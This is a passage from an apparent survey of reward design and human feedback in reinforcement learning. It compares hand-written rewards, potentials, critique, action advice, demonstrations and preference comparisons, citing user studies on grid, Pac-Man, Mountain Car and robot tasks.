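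One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 2,000 episodes (400,000 steps), agents trained with this function were free of hunger for about 94,000 steps when the discount factor γ was 0.8, but only about 13,000 when it was 0.99. A smaller test with 107 reward functions and four learning algorithms gave correlations from −0.08 to 0.25.

Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, one hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. All the available algorithms could learn from the true score alone, yet 97% of participants shaped the reward. They tried about four reward functions each.

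More than half of the final reward functions (53%) gave the highest return to a wrong policy in at least one layout of the grid. One participant chose −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for being only thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry and 1 for being neither. An agent can collect 0.3 on most steps by staying at the water and never eating, even though the ranking of the four states looks sensible.

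The cause is the same mistake the dog trainers made in Ho and colleagues' experiments. Of the 30 participants, 83% chose numbers according to how good each condition was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up. A potential function would have suited this way of thinking much better. If the designer had used the four numbers as potentials and kept the true score as the task reward, the ranking could not have changed the best policy.

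Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their reward to a learning algorithm or its settings. The researchers retested every function a participant had tried with three standard algorithms. They counted the final function as overfitted if an earlier one beat it by 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes with any of the three. That is a difference of only 4 steps per episode, and the retest ignored the settings the participant had chosen. The figure is therefore better evidence that rewards transfer poorly than that people choose them badly. Some differences were much larger, however. One participant discarded a function that scored 138,092 with one of the algorithms and submitted one that scored 1,031.

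### Minutes of attention

The main effort in giving feedback is the time a person spends watching, which varies a great deal. A skilled trainer using COACH taught a robot each of five behaviours in under two minutes, and people using Deep TAMER trained an agent to play Bowling well in 15 minutes.

At the other extreme, each training run in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) took 1 to 1.5 hours on a 5 × 5 version of Pac-Man or on cart-pole, although people gave feedback on only about 1% of the steps. A run on a larger Pac-Man board took about 11 times as long, or up to 17 hours, so the researchers didn't try it with people. A designer can reuse a formula in every run with no extra work, but people have to spend the same time giving live feedback again unless the program has saved it.

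A person can compare two recorded attempts quickly, but a task can require thousands of comparisons. Müller and Kudenko's image-based system used about 5,000 per task, which would take a person about seven hours at five seconds each.

People's attention also declines. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, describe earlier work in which teachers became bored and frustrated when a program kept asking them questions. Giving feedback early can partly make up for this. In Yu and colleagues' Pac-Man tests, feedback early in training helped much more than the same amount spread over the whole run or saved for the end.

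### Telling the agent what to do

A person can also tell the agent what to do next instead of judging an action afterwards. *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening, 2018) compared these two ways of teaching in a grid where an agent must rescue an injured person and avoid radiation. With action advice, the trainer says "right", and the agent moves right for a set number of steps before it goes back to learning by itself. It also stores the advice for each state it passed through. With critique, the trainer praises or criticises the agent's moves, and the Advise algorithm treats this feedback as evidence about which actions are correct.

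A simulated trainer needed to give only two pieces of advice, "down" and then "right", for the agent to take the shortest route in its first episode. In another simulation, an agent that received advice on 20% of its steps learned faster than one that received critique on 98%.

Krening then asked 24 people who were not experts in machine learning to train both agents by voice. They found the agent that took advice less frustrating, clearer, quicker to respond, more intelligent and better at doing what they wanted, and all five differences were statistically significant. That agent also took less time to train and earned more reward, although people gave both agents about the same amount of input.

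Advice has an advantage partly because it gives the agent more information than criticism does. "Right" picks out one of four directions, while "bad" only rules one out. The speech software may also have favoured advice, because it had to recognise only four words of advice, whereas people could phrase their criticism freely, and a program trained on film reviews then classified each remark as positive or negative.

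Bignold and colleagues made the two signals more equal by giving 20 students two keys each and half a second per step to help an agent in Mountain Car. Ten students could approve or disapprove of the last action, and ten could tell the agent to accelerate left or right. Those who suggested actions intervened on almost twice the share of steps that the others did, and their input was more accurate.

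They also felt that the agent followed them better, but the evidence for this is weak. The p-value was 0.1146, exactly the threshold that Bignold and colleagues set for significance. Their method of using approval was also flawed because it added 1 to a task reward of −1 per step, so an agent that received approval at every step lost nothing by never reaching the goal.

In Kircher's master's thesis, advice also worked better than feedback in most experiments with real people. The agent's obedience seems to matter as well as the information it receives. *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a 2019 experiment by Krening and Feigh in which people's satisfaction with teaching an agent was closely linked to how quickly it responded and how well it followed advice.

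But an agent that always obeys can't do better than its trainer in the states the advice covers. Krening accepts this limit because the aim is for the agent to do the task the way the person wants. In the rescue game, four pieces of advice led the agent around the radiation in 12 steps instead of 10, and its reward fell from 102 to 100. If the trainer is wrong, the agent repeats the mistake until someone corrects it. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020) point out in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of advice also requires a person who knows a nearly optimal policy. According to Bignold and colleagues, a critic only has to be able to judge the result of an action.

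### Using the same feedback in different ways

The results of human critique depend heavily on how the program uses it. In seven of eight comparisons by Griffith and colleagues, Advise did better than adding the same simulated labels to the reward. Advise also converts labels into values by counting them, as a NeurIPS reviewer objected, but it never adds those counts to the agent's return.

Yu and colleagues let the program choose among four methods that Knox and Stone had tested: adding the trainer's feedback to the reward, adding it to the value estimates, using it only when choosing an action, and sometimes handing control to the trainer. Before each episode, the program picks a method at random, favouring those with a good record of task reward. Afterwards it updates every method's record, giving the most weight to methods that would probably have taken the same actions.

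Ten volunteers tested the methods in Pac-Man and cart-pole. In Pac-Man, the adaptive program learned fastest, and the two methods that act directly on the agent's choices beat the two that change rewards or values. In cart-pole, each single method was only slightly better than learning without help. Yu and colleagues think that the continuous motion made people tired and prone to errors. They compared learning curves without statistical tests, so it is hard to say how reliable the smaller differences are.

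In cart-pole simulations, when the trainer advised at every step and was wrong half the time, all four methods did worse than an agent without advice, and the one that hands over control never settled on a policy. When the trainer was right 51% of the time, adding the feedback to the reward worked slightly better than no advice. When the trainer was right 80% of the time, every method sped up learning even with advice on only 1% of steps.

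Simulated trainers are convenient, but they don't behave like people. In Pac-Man, real people taught better than the simulated trainer. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the program, which had only one winning strategy and gave negative feedback on good moves that weren't part of it. Sahni, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, mention an earlier study with the same result and a similar explanation.

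Their own simulations gave mixed results. In a grid with pits, they compared a trainer that praised every optimal action with one that praised only the optimal route beside the pits. The agent's reward stayed measurably below the optimum until episode 177 with the first trainer and until episode 109 with the second. Praise for a single route kept the agent from exploring the rest of the grid. But in a larger grid with wide corridors, praising a single route was the slowest strategy, so a trainer can't rely on either approach in every environment.

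### Demonstrations

Demonstrations take a different kind of effort because the teacher has to perform the task. A thesis by Suay (2016) compared three ways for untrained people to teach a humanoid robot to catch objects. In two of them, the robot learned from demonstrations, and in the third it used reinforcement learning with rewards and guidance from the teacher. Suay concluded that reinforcement learning had high potential but was hard to use because it was slow. In an earlier experiment in the thesis, guidance about which object to handle shortened training, and it helped more when the task had more states.

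Demonstrations and reinforcement learning also work well together. Suay had three people of different skill levels each play 20 episodes of a simulated soccer game. Agents that started from these recordings ended up playing better than agents that started without them, even when the teacher wasn't very good. Suay then used demonstrations to work out a shaping reward in a maze and in Mario, so the teacher didn't have to write one. This method outperformed earlier methods of learning from demonstrations.

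### Feedback against written knowledge

None of the experiments above compares human feedback with written rules or plans on the same task. This is a serious gap, because a designer often has to choose between writing rules and hiring people to give feedback.

Krening's simulation comes closest to such a comparison. "First down, then right" is a two-step plan, even though the trainer gives it while the agent moves. It took far less input than critique did. But almost anyone could write that plan for a small grid when the whole map is visible to them.

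Mountain Car would make the comparison even more one-sided. Bignold and colleagues told their participants in advance that the solution is to keep accelerating in the direction the car is already moving. This rule takes two or three lines of code and solves the task without training. Atari Bowling is closer to the opposite case, because most people would struggle to write down how to aim.

A fair test would use a task that people can partly describe and also judge by eye, such as DoorKey with an unfamiliar layout, and give each group the same amount of time. For the group that writes rules, this should include the time spent programming detectors for events such as "the agent has the key". Many papers on plans and reward machines leave that time out.

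The next table compares the main sources of guidance. The times come from different tasks and people, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Source | Skill needed | Human time | Typical error | Guarantee about the best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written bonus | Programming, and an understanding of how rewards add up | 45 minutes to 3 hours per design | Loops; a reward that suits only one learner | None in general |
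| Hand-written potential | Programming, and a rough idea of which states are promising | Probably similar to a bonus | Slow learning if the estimates mislead | Unchanged, if γ matches and terminal potentials are zero |
| Praise and criticism | Recognising a good action | 2 minutes to 1.5 hours of watching per run | Praise for loops; lapses of attention | None if added to the reward; fading it out lets the task reward decide |
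| Suggested actions | Knowing what to do next | Less than critique in Krening's test | The agent keeps following bad advice | None if the agent always obeys |
| Demonstrations | Performing the task | 20 episodes of play in Suay's soccer test | The agent copies the teacher's weaknesses | Depends on how the program uses them |
| Comparisons of attempts | Recognising the better of two results | About 7 hours for 5,000 choices | The agent exploits errors in the learned reward | None that the learned reward matches people's aims |
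| Rules and plans | Naming subgoals, or writing formal descriptions | Rarely measured | Missing or unnecessary steps; unreliable sensors | Unchanged if used only as a potential; none if the rules define the task |
| Language or vision model | Describing the task and checking the result | Short to write, longer to check | Bonuses that outweigh the goal; misjudged images | None for reward code; unchanged for a fixed potential |
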